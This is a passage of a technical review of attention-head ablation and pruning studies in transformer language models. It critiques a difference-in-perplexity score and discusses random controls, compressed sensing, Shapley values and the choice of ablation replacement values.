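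Removing heads at random can do a lot of damage. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* reports a perplexity of 140.10 after removing 30% of heads at random, about six times the 23.37 after removing the 30% with the smallest weights. An and colleagues pruned a much smaller share, so these figures don't apply to their experiments, but they show why the damage from removing a chosen set of heads means little without a comparison to random removal.

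An and colleagues also don't say whether they pruned the heads before or after fine-tuning on B. If they pruned them before, the rest of the model had 100,000 steps to adapt and still failed, which would be strong evidence that it needed those heads. If they pruned them afterwards, the remaining layers received inputs unlike any in training, which could explain the failure.

Later studies use better controls. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) removes random heads from a specified layer, taking the rest from other layers if that one has too few. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* goes further, drawing five random sets of 25 heads that match the chosen heads' distribution across layers. Removing these random sets degraded the model's concept representation more than removing the repetition heads of interest did.

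*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses a comparison that would suit An and colleagues' question well. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it separately ablated heads sensitive to a problem's abstract structure, heads sensitive to its content, and random heads. The effect on the logit gap between answers differed clearly between the abstract and content groups, and between the content and random groups. An equivalent test on T5 would separately prune the 36 heads with the highest DPC, the 36 with the lowest, and 36 random heads from the same layers, then evaluate each pruned model on shallow and deep sentences.

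### How perplexity distorts the subtraction

DPC depends on the starting perplexities, because the same increase in log loss raises a high perplexity more than a low one. Better controls on the pruning wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose that pruning a head adds 0.2 to the log loss on every example in both sets. This multiplies both perplexities by exp(0.2), or 1.22. A fine-tuning perplexity of 1.10 rises by 0.24, and a test perplexity of 2.00 rises by 0.44. The DPC is 0.20, even though the head affects both sets equally.

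If a head adds δ to the log loss everywhere, then

DPC = (exp(δ) − 1) × (average test perplexity − average fine-tuning perplexity)

Any head that matters to the model generally will therefore have a positive DPC whenever the test set is harder, and its DPC grows faster than the damage. With the same starting perplexities, a δ of 1 gives a DPC of 1.55, nearly eight times the DPC for a δ of 0.2. Ranking heads by DPC could put generally important ones at the top.

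Subtracting changes in log loss would avoid this. The change for each set would be the log loss without the head minus the log loss with it, and the result would be the test change minus the fine-tuning change. The table applies both calculations to heads 1 and 2, and to a head 3 that adds 0.2 everywhere in a model with a higher test perplexity.

| Invented head | Fine-tuning perplexity | Test perplexity | DPC | Difference in log loss changes |
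|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 → 1.15 | 1.50 → 2.40 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.10 → 1.60 | 1.50 → 2.05 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1.10 → 1.34 | 2.00 → 2.44 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Head 1 stands out on either measure. Head 2 changes sign in log loss, where it matters slightly more for the fine-tuning set. Head 3 drops to zero, as it should.

An and colleagues don't report the starting perplexities, so the size of this distortion in T5-Base is unknown. It may have been modest, since a model that gets 92.8% of the test sentences completely right probably has a low perplexity on most of them. The sentences it gets wrong are a bigger concern, because DPC averages the perplexities of individual examples, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. Suppose pruning one head leaves nine sentences at a perplexity of 1.1 and raises the tenth from 1.1 to 11.1, while pruning another head raises all ten from 1.1 to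 2.1. The average rise is 1.0 in both cases. In log loss, the average rises are 0.23 and 0.65, so the head with the broader effect scores nearly three times higher.

Log loss still has a distortion, because removing the same contribution from a head raises it less when the model is more confident. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and a head adds 2 to the logit gap in favour of the right one. If the gap is 4 with the head in place, removing the head cuts it to 2 and raises the log loss by only 0.11. If the gap is 1, it falls to −1 and the log loss rises by 1.0. The model has trained repeatedly on the fine-tuning examples and is presumably more confident about them, so both versions of the measure would tend to underestimate what a head does there. Comparing logit gaps directly would help with this.

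### Other differences between the two sets

The subtraction isolates a transferred grammar only if grammar is the one thing that the test sentences demand more of. They differ from the fine-tuning sentences in at least three ways:

- *Length:* The average target has 76.6 tokens, against 10.5 in the fine-tuning set. Perplexity is an average per token, so extra length doesn't raise it automatically. But a head that keeps track of the model's place in a long sentence would matter far more on the test set without holding any grammar.
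- *Depth:* Some heads may be needed only when clauses are nested many times. Recursion is part of the grammar, but it isn't the whole of it.
- *Familiarity:* The model has trained on one set and not the other. A head that helps with any new sentence could have a high DPC.

A set of new but shallow sentences from task B would separate familiarity from the other two. An and colleagues already had held-out sentences of this kind, which they used to decide when to stop fine-tuning. They could also have calculated DPC on their other grammar test, which covers phrases attached to subjects. A head that stores the grammar in general should score highly on both grammar tests, while one that specialises in long chains of clauses should score highly only on the test that contains them.

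The fine-tuning sentences require grammar too. "Emma liked that a girl saw" has a subject, a verb and a nested clause, and the model has to order them correctly in the target. If a head handles this ordering at every depth of nesting, pruning it raises perplexity on both sets, and subtracting one increase from the other removes much of the evidence. DPC is therefore best suited to finding heads for the grammar that only the test set needs, and a head with a DPC near zero may still be involved in grammar.

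Rules and memorised answers may also share components, which makes subtraction harder to interpret. In *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), small transformers learned to add four-digit numbers from examples of which 5% had wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers but still calculated the right ones in their intermediate layers. After the third of four layers, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the residual stream for about half of the memorised examples. After the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced it almost every time.

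Du and colleagues also taught models to combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. The components that produced memorised wrong answers overlapped heavily with those that produced correct new answers, and the second group appeared to be a subset of the first. Removing a model's internal record of the mentor made the model worse at recalling wrong answers, even though it could in principle have recalled them without identifying the mentor. These were individual wrong answers, whereas An and colleagues were trying to subtract knowledge of a whole task. But if the same overlap occurs in T5, heads used for both memorisation and grammar would have a low DPC despite being essential for the grammar.

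Measuring the two sets separately is still worthwhile. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. A string such as "())(" distinguishes the rules because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong. The effect of ablating attention on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on strings like this, so a researcher could not have inferred one from the other.

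Their results also show how a head could have a high DPC without storing a rule. Of the most common type of head that tracked nesting depth, 25% switched to a different attention pattern on the new strings. Some models without regularisation also accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket, a crude shortcut they didn't use on familiar strings. Li and colleagues attribute this to a circuit left over from early in training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar data. Removing such a circuit would have little effect on the training distribution but a large one outside it. If the shortcut happened to give the right answer on the test set, the heads behind it would look just like head 1.

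### Heads that only matter together

DPC is measured by pruning one head at a time, so it misses heads that compensate for each other's removal. Both heads in such a pair can have a DPC near zero, even though pruning them together might ruin the model's answers. Pruning the top 36 heads together tests whether they matter as a group, but it cannot identify a pair ranked outside the top 36.

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) instead removes heads from GPT-2 cumulatively. It ranks heads by how accurately their attention distinguishes plausible nouns from implausible ones, selects those that score above 70% in each of two comparisons, and prunes them in order of accuracy. After each removal, it measures the log loss at the verb, where plausibility should affect the prediction. Cumulative removal shows how damage builds up across a group, and measuring only at the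 verb avoids averaging over unrelated words. The ranking still considers heads individually, so a different order could give a different curve.

Testing every group of heads is infeasible because 432 heads form 93,096 pairs and more than 13 million groups of three. A practical compromise would be to prune a moderately sized set of candidate heads, then restore or remove its members one at a time. Restoring a head to the pruned model can reveal a contribution that other heads masked in the intact model.

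### Other scores based on two datasets

No later study appears to have used DPC, even to repeat the T5 experiment. Other researchers score parts of a model on both general and specialised data, but usually to decide what to protect during further training or what to keep when making the model smaller. They want to preserve components that matter for either kind of data, so they combine the two scores, whereas An and colleagues subtract one from the other.

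*Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge* (Ke, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes DGA, the closest work on attention heads. DGA aims to train RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on text from a specialised field without overwriting its general knowledge of language. It multiplies each head's output by a gate fixed at 1 and calculates the gradient, which is how sensitive a chosen loss is to a small change in that gate. The average size of the gradient is the head's importance, so the 144 heads don't have to be pruned one by one.

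The loss is hard to choose because ordinary prediction loss on medical papers would measure a head's importance for medical papers rather than for general knowledge, and the researchers didn't have RoBERTa's original training data. They therefore run the same text through the model twice with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of its activations, and measure how far the two outputs diverge. A head that strongly affects this divergence counts as important for general knowledge. Training then reduces the updates to each head in proportion to its importance score, so a head with a score of zero is updated as usual.

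The importance scores appear to be useful. Over tasks from six fields, the full method averaged 78.74, against 76.40 for ordinary training on the specialised text and 76.43 for the same method with random scores, which it beat in all six. The full method also includes a loss that pushes the model's full representation away from a version weighted by the general scores. Without this loss, the evidence for protecting heads is weaker. Protection alone averaged 77.11, and its whole advantage over the random version came from camera reviews. The two averages were practically identical on the other five tasks, although the random version also used the extra loss.

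As evidence that the scores measure general knowledge, Ke and colleagues calculated them separately from each field's text and found average cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.92. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. But the scores could be similar for other reasons. Importance scores are never negative, and lists without negative numbers tend to have high cosine similarity. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Heads that make the model sensitive to dropout for reasons unrelated to language would also score consistently across fields.

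DAS, the follow-up in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models* (Ke, Shao and colleagues, 2023), trains on several fields in turn and scores heads and neurons separately for each field. The first score comes from the dropout method and the later ones from the model's ability to fill in missing words in each field. DAS then takes the highest score each unit has received. Suppose a head scores 0.9 for general knowledge and 0.8 for restaurant reviews. The maximum is 0.9, so DAS protects the head. Subtracting the scores would give 0.1 and make the head look unimportant, which is reasonable when looking for differences but would be a serious mistake when deciding which heads to protect.

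Ke and colleagues also tested whether Wikipedia could stand in for general knowledge. Calculating the general score from ordinary word prediction on Wikipedia gave an average result of 76.39, below the 76.95 from skipping that score. The dropout method gave 77.75 on the same Wikipedia text and 77.93 on the specialised text. Their explanation is that word prediction identifies what matters for Wikipedia in particular. An and colleagues' baseline has a similar weakness, since it measures what matters for the particular sentences in the fine-tuning set, including some grammar.

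D-Pruner scores individual weights rather than whole heads. In *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first estimate how much the log loss on general web text would change if a weight were set to zero. They add these estimates to the training loss on medical or legal text as a penalty for changing generally important weights, then calculate a final score from the combined loss. Using log loss avoids the exponential distortion in DPC. But D-Pruner's score, unlike DPC, ignores the direction of the change, so a weight that harms the model can rank as highly as one that helps it by the same amount.

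Combining general and specialised data well has proved difficult. Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2025) report in *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* that D-Pruner doesn't consistently beat pruning methods that use only general text. Their own method, MixCal, blends the model's internal activations on general and specialised text before calculating which weights to keep. This adds a term that depends on how closely the two sets of activations align, which separate importance scores for each dataset cannot capture. After they removed half the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, MixCal kept 88.6% of the original accuracy on legal tasks, compared with 77.2% for D-Pruner and 72.9% for SparseGPT, a general method.

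*GPrune-LLM* (2026) tried simpler combinations: averaging the scores from two datasets, averaging the ranks, and pooling the text. These could improve the fit to the two datasets but didn't improve performance more broadly. The choice of data also matters with a single dataset. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), a model pruned using mathematics problems scored 40.8% on a mathematics test and 58.5% on a test of general knowledge. Pruning with web text instead gave 38.9% and 61.7%. Neither study is about attention heads specifically, but both make it risky to treat an importance score as a fixed property of a component. A head's DPC is likewise specific to the pair of sentence sets.

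One alternative to subtraction keeps the components that are important for both datasets. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) ranks heads by how much ablating them affects memorised text from several domains, takes the top 20% for each domain, and counts the overlap. About 1.4% of heads in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model were important in every domain. This approach would split the heads important for An and colleagues' deep sentences into those also important for shallow sentences and those important only for deep ones. The shared heads could hold grammar, vocabulary or something more basic, and distinguishing between these possibilities would require a further test with new words.

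The other alternative is to work out what the heads do. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for heads that handle rules such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. It picks candidates by their causal effect on the answer, then checks whether their attention fits a proposed procedure. Under that procedure, one group should attend from the end of an incomplete sequence to the last item of each earlier example, where the same abstract variable appeared. It did, more strongly for the second example than the first. An and colleagues offer no comparable account of what their dozen heads attend to or pass on.

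## Removing heads from trained models and measuring what is lost

An and colleagues designed their own training tasks, so they knew what the tasks had in common. Most researchers who look for concepts in attention heads start from a finished model and have no such control over what it learned. They remove heads, measure the damage to the ability they are studying, and compare it with the damage to other abilities. This directly tests whether the heads are selective for that ability, but the result depends a lot on which other abilities the researchers choose.

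### Redundant heads

In early experiments, removing a single head usually made little difference to a model's performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head a gate that they could set to 0 or 1. In a model that translates English into French, they switched off the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest drop was about half a point from a score of 36.05.

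Michel and colleagues tested how well the remaining heads in a layer could make up for missing ones by removing all but one of its 16 heads. Most layers still worked with a single head, but some did not. The last layer of encoder-decoder attention, where the decoder reads the encoder's output, was by far the worst affected. Even with its best head kept, the score fell by 13.56 points.

They then removed heads from the whole model in order of importance, which they estimated from the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's gate. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of a BERT model's before the damage became noticeable. After that, performance fell sharply. Encoder-decoder attention was again the most fragile part. An and colleagues' top 36 heads in T5 were mostly near the encoder-decoder boundary, so pruning there may do unusual damage whatever the heads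 contain.

Michel and colleagues also found that the effects of removing individual heads on one dataset had a correlation above 0.5 with the effects on another. This makes a particular concept harder to locate, because a head whose removal has a large effect on every dataset will rank near the top whichever concept is being tested.

### A plausibility head that turned out to be general

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* measures how removing attention heads affects GPT-2's sensitivity to plausibility. A plate can shatter and a letter can't, so GPT-2 should assign "shattered" a higher probability when the sentence is about a plate. In the intact model, log loss on the verb was 4.81 bits lower with the plausible noun. Removing the 18 heads whose attention favoured plausible nouns cut this difference to 0.77 bits, too little to distinguish from zero. Removing 18 random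 heads left a difference of 2.40 bits, averaged over 100 draws.

The sharpest fall came from removing one head, number 10 in layer 0 (counting from zero), which made the verb harder to predict after any noun. The log loss rose by 2.79 bits on average, more than the 1.89 bits from removing 18 random heads. This weakens the evidence that the group of heads holds knowledge of plausibility in particular.

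As a control, the study removed each of GPT-2's 144 heads in turn and measured how well the model predicted a Hans Christian Andersen story. The intact model averaged 5.47 bits per token (a perplexity of about 44), and removing head (0, 10) raised this to 7.27 bits (about 154). The study reports the bit figures themselves as perplexity. For 95% of heads, the change was less than 0.1 bits. The story has only 41 sentences, but a longer text would be unlikely to close so large a gap. Head (0, 10) contributes to predicting English in general, and without the control it would have looked like the most important plausibility head in the model.

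Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 on a quite different task, copying. Given four random words followed by the first three again, the model should produce the fourth. The five heads whose removal did the most harm included the same head, (0, 10), and three others in the first two layers.

Huang's controls are stricter than most. He chose the five heads using 100 examples and measured their effects on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads, or of 1,000 sets matched by layer, had as large an average effect.

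The heads therefore matter for copying, but there was little sign that their effect is specific to it. The effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition problems, and a test of how often random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference gave a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did show a specific effect, with a p-value of 0.001.

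Much of this would not have shown up in accuracy. GPT-2 gets none of the additions right, so its accuracy can't fall, and it gets 99.5% of the copying right, so it can become much less confident without giving a different answer. Log loss reflects such changes, but a few extreme examples can dominate its average. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models (2026)* therefore takes the median loss after each removal, and reports that head rankings are less stable without the median.

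### Searching by removing random sets

Removing heads one at a time takes a lot of compute in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ranking them takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search removes the head whose removal does the most damage, retests the remaining heads, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes about 5,100 evaluations.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduced this to as few as 100. Compressed sensing is a technique for reconstructing a signal from a small number of measurements when most of the signal is close to zero. Here, the signal is the list of how much each head matters, and the search works as follows:

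1. Take a sample of about 100 questions from the target task.
2. Draw a random set of heads, set their outputs to zero, and record the model's accuracy on the sample.
3. Repeat with new sets, balancing the draws so that every head is absent about equally often.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were absent, with a penalty that pushes most of the estimated effects to zero.
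5. Remove the five heads with the most negative effects, and test the model on the full task and on other tasks.

With M runs, let yᵢ be the accuracy in run i, and let Φᵢⱼ be 1 if head j was absent from that run and 0 otherwise. The regression, known as the Lasso, chooses a baseline β₀ and an effect xⱼ for each head to minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in predicting accuracy. The second penalises the total size of the effects, and λ sets the balance between them.

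The method relies on two assumptions. *Sparsity* means that only a few heads matter much for the task. *Additivity* means that removing several heads together lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

A toy model with six heads, A to F, shows what each assumption does. The intact model scores 80%, and each head is absent from two of four runs:

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy |
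|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

B is the only head absent from both bad runs, which suggests that removing it lowers the score by 30 points. This inference took four runs, whereas testing each head separately would take six. But the scores would be the same if removing A, B, C, D or F lowered the score by 10 points each and removing E raised it by 20. The penalty favors the first explanation because its effects add up to 30, ignoring their signs, while those in the second add up to 70.

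Four runs are no longer enough when a second head matters. If removing B lowers the score by 30 points and removing E lowers it by 10, the losses in the four runs are 30, 10, 30 and 10. The losses would be the same if A accounted for 10 points, B for 20 and F for 10. Both explanations also add up to 40 points, so the regression can't distinguish them. The method needs more runs when more heads matter.

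Additivity fails if heads can replace each other. Suppose either head B or head D is enough to do the job. Only run 3 removes both, so only run 3 shows a loss. Every head removed in run 3 is also removed in another run, so no single head's effect can explain the scores. The regression has to spread the loss over several heads, and it may well attribute some of it to F, which does nothing.

Bair and colleagues' search was fairly coarse. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 runs with 2% of the heads removed in each, so each head was removed about twice, each time along with about 20 others. The 100 evaluations also exclude those needed to choose these settings. They recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three removal rates and keeping the combination that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than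 testing every head once.

### Mathematics heads in Llama

The main target was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, on which Llama-3.1-8B scores 78.5%. The comparison tests were HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which cover common sense, reading and general knowledge. This is what removing five heads cost, in percentage points:

| How the five heads were chosen | Evaluations | GSM8K | Average of comparison tests |
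|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| Testing each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 2.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| At random | none | 6.0 | 1.1 |

The compressed-sensing figures are averages over three random seeds. On the comparison tests, removing the mathematics heads did no more damage than removing random heads, which is good evidence that the mathematics heads are selective.

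The heads are unlikely to be for writing long answers, even though GSM8K requires a written solution and the comparison tests don't. Removing the same heads lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test with short answers by 60.2 points, and removing heads chosen using that test lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points.

Removing only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 caused most of the loss, lowering the score by about 35 points. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already identified both heads by other means, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If so, the heads may fetch the numbers while other components do the calculation. Removing them would ruin the model's arithmetic whether they fetch the numbers or calculate with them, so the ablation doesn't show which they do.

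In preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and removed most of the others. The heads are therefore necessary for the task but not sufficient.

The search finds a damaging set more reliably than it finds the same set each time. On average, it recovered only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested singly with 100 evaluations, and just over half with 300. Bair and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the task, because if only two heads matter much, the other three places go to heads with small effects that are hard to rank. That explains part of the disagreement, but at 100 evaluations the search also found only half of the top two.

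Results for other abilities varied. Removing five heads chosen for programming lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a coding test by 11.7 points and Qwen-2.5-3B's by 49.0. Removing five heads chosen for swearing reduced the amount of profanity in Llama's answers by 80%. The prompts for that test ask the model to list or suggest swear words, so a model that declined would score as badly as one that could no longer produce them.

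Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but the mathematics results don't support this well. Among the Qwen models, the one with 14 billion parameters lost 23.3 points, less than the 7-billion model (60.5) or the 3-billion one (31.7). The smallest Llama lost fewer points than the largest, 22.8 against 40.6, but its original score was only 32.9, so it lost a larger share of its score (69% against 52%).

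Random controls become more important as the number of removed heads grows. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models (2026)*, removing 50 heads chosen for their role in multilingual retrieval cut Llama-3.1-8B's average score on mathematics in four languages from 60.7% to 2.5%, while removing 50 random heads cut it to 42.0%. The random removal lowered the score by 6 points in English and 34 in Swahili, so someone who tested only those two languages might wrongly conclude that the random heads were specific to Swahili.

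### Universal heads and a head for a question format

Bair and colleagues found some of the same heads whatever task they searched for. They call these *universal heads* and left them out of the task-specific lists, so part of the selectivity in their results comes from this filtering. Most of the universal heads are in the first two layers, such as head (0, 10) in GPT-2.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head 29 in layer 1 lowered the score on GSM8K by 77.3 points and on MMLU by 44.8. The model then tended to repeat a sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every programming question in one set with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. The removal therefore damaged something more basic than the model's ability in mathematics or programming.

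The label "universal" is a little too strong, though. Removing head 31 in the same layer lowered scores by 77.2 points on GSM8K and 47.8 on HellaSwag, but by only 0.2 on MMLU. Without the HellaSwag result, the head would look almost entirely specialized for mathematics.

The smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, have a head whose role could be misread with more serious consequences. Bair and colleagues were searching for heads behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing one head lowered the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Scores on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge hardly changed. On that evidence alone, a developer could mistake the head for a store of dangerous knowledge and want to delete it.

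But the score on MMLU, which covers ordinary academic subjects, fell to chance too. A single head is unlikely to store the facts of virology, cybersecurity and law while leaving the model able to answer ARC's science questions. WMDP and MMLU both normally list four lettered options and score the model on the letter, whereas ARC scoring usually compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. The head more likely connects an answer to its letter, or does something similar. A model without it could still store the hazardous facts and give them when asked in a different format.

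Asking the same questions without lettered options would test this directly. Results from the 8-billion-parameter model offer some indirect support. That model has no comparable head for lettered questions, but removing head 31 in layer 1 has the reverse effect. HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC scores fall by 22 to 48 points, while MMLU and WMDP scores change by at most half a point. The scores again split by question format rather than subject.

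### Averaging over many sets of heads

Compressed sensing treats interactions between heads as noise, while Shapley values include them in each head's average contribution. Shapley values were devised in game theory to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Here the players are heads and the reward is the model's score.

Start with every head switched off and switch them on one at a time in a random order. A head's contribution is the change in the score when it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

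φ(h) = average over orders of [score(earlier heads and h) − score(earlier heads)]

In the earlier toy example, either head B or head D is enough to raise the score from 50% to 80%. Removing just one from the intact model doesn't change the score, so testing them one at a time gives both an importance of zero. When heads are added in a random order, whichever of the two comes first adds 30 points and the other adds none. Each comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 15 points.

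Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every possible set of heads. A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ such sets, so Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, instead removed heads from the full model in random orders, stopping each run once fewer than half remained. They also stopped sampling a head when they were fairly confident that it wasn't harmful. Even so, the method took about 100 times as much computation as gradient scores. Because it never samples small sets of heads, it also can't show what a head would contribute if most of the others were removed.

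In return, it shows whether a head helps or harms, while Michel and colleagues' gradient score gives only the size of the effect. Held and Yang trained the multilingual model XLM-R in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the heads with negative values improved accuracy by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages, while removing the same number at random usually reduced it.

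One head had a positive value for Swahili and a negative value for the other 14 languages. Removing it along with the other heads that were harmful in English reduced Swahili accuracy only from 63.4% to 63.3%. The head's main effect seems to be interference with the other languages, and any benefit to Swahili is very small.

Random controls matter even when removing heads improves accuracy. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy at labelling parts of speech in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%.

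Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the method to grammar. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. Both sentences tested the same construction, but the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the two wouldn't match word for word. For example, "These casseroles disgust Kayla" might appear with an unrelated sentence whose verb doesn't agree with its subject. The researchers calculated a Shapley value for each of the 144 heads on each of 67 constructions, then grouped the constructions by the similarity of these values.

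Related constructions often fell into the same group. One group was mainly *island effects*, which are limits on where a question word can come from. For example, "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" is fine, but "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" isn't. The grouping was imperfect, since irregular past participles were placed with words such as "ever" that normally need a negative.

To check the groups, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten most important heads for one construction and tested the others, expecting more damage to constructions in the same group than to those outside it. Accuracy fell almost linearly as they removed a construction's top heads, from the first to the tenth. That looks different from mathematics in Llama, where removing two heads caused most of the damage, and it suggests that these models spread each construction over more heads.

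### Heads for particular languages

Other studies have used similar methods on more recent models to find heads that are important for a whole language. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) estimated each head's importance for a language from gradients on Wikipedia text, then removed the top 2%. In Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, removing the Chinese heads raised perplexity on Chinese from 8.66 to 14.1, while removing random heads raised it only to 8.94. For almost every language, removing its own heads did more damage than removing another language's. Each comparison uses the same text, so differences in starting perplexity don't distort it.

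Raw increases in perplexity distort comparisons between languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose by 4.23 for Korean and 3.49 for Indonesian, which makes Korean look worse affected. But Indonesian started at only 2.98, compared with 10.92 for Korean. In log loss, the increase is larger for Indonesian (0.78) than for Korean (0.33).

Liu and colleagues also found heads that were important for every language and, like Bair and colleagues, excluded them from the specific lists. In Aya, these made up about 1% of heads. Removing them lowered the average summary score by 12.3 points, and some of the output became repetitive or nonsensical.

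*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026), a smaller study, removed heads one at a time from a compressed version of Aya. It used the same 500 questions in English and Hindi, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers, and reports that removing some heads affected only one of the languages. The evidence is weaker than Liu and colleagues'. The study tested 384 heads in two languages, and a 5% significance threshold would flag about 38 of those 768 comparisons by chance. It also covered only 12 of the later layers, whereas Liu and colleagues found most of the important heads in the lower layers.

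Even Liu and colleagues' results don't show that a head stores an abstract concept. Chinese has its own characters as well as its own grammar, and a head that only processes the characters would pass all of these tests.

### How the replacement value changes a ranking

Nearly all of these studies replace a head's output with zeros, and a different replacement can change which heads look important. Suppose one head adds 5 in some direction for every sentence, while another adds 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones. Zero ablation shifts the total by 5 for the first head and by 2 for the second, so the first will probably look more important. Mean ablation instead replaces a head's output with its average across sentences. If half the sentences are singular and half are plural, this leaves the first head's output unchanged and removes all the information from the second, so the second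 looks more important.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from removing a component. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried, and only this loss shows what the component contributed. *Spoofing* is the effect of replacing the component's output with something misleading, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or create a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

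Their solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the information about the particular input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of the damage measured by zero ablation came from spoofing.

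Li and Janson also compared the rankings of all 156 heads and feed-forward blocks with the ranking from activation patching, using a version of each sentence with different names. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Output from another random sentence | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 0.907 |

Patching isn't a perfect standard, but zero ablation clearly gives different results from the other methods. The best constant is also limited because it depends on the test sentences. If nine in ten had plural subjects, the constant would probably signal a plural, and a head that tracks grammatical number would appear to matter less than it does.

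The choice of replacement value makes less difference in some cases. When Bair and colleagues repeated the removal of their mathematics heads with mean ablation, the GSM8K score fell by 36.3 points instead of 40.6. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of the numbers in the heads' outputs in Mistral 7B. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random text. Most of these numbers average close to zero, which would explain why means and zeros gave such similar results. However, the experiment didn't rank the heads, and rankings can differ even when overall accuracy is similar.

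*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies heads that emerge when models learn to reason. It found that mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of heads, so it uses zero ablation instead. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's whole output, including the constant part.

Huang found a more basic mistake in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2. The code set one twelfth of the entries to zero after the layer had added its 12 heads' outputs together, which removed a small part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the five heads ranked most important were entirely different.

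## Learned gates that switch many heads at once

Removing heads one at a time can overlook backups, such as those that GPT-2 small has for the indirect-object task (choosing "Mary" over "John"). *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed the three heads that contribute most to predicting the right name. This shrank the gap between the two names' logits by only 5%, because other heads compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured one of these backups, head 6 in layer 10, which added 0.07 to the gap in the intact model and 0.21 once the main heads were removed.

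Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a starker case in the connections between GPT-2's components. Cutting any one of three particular connections left accuracy on the same task at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

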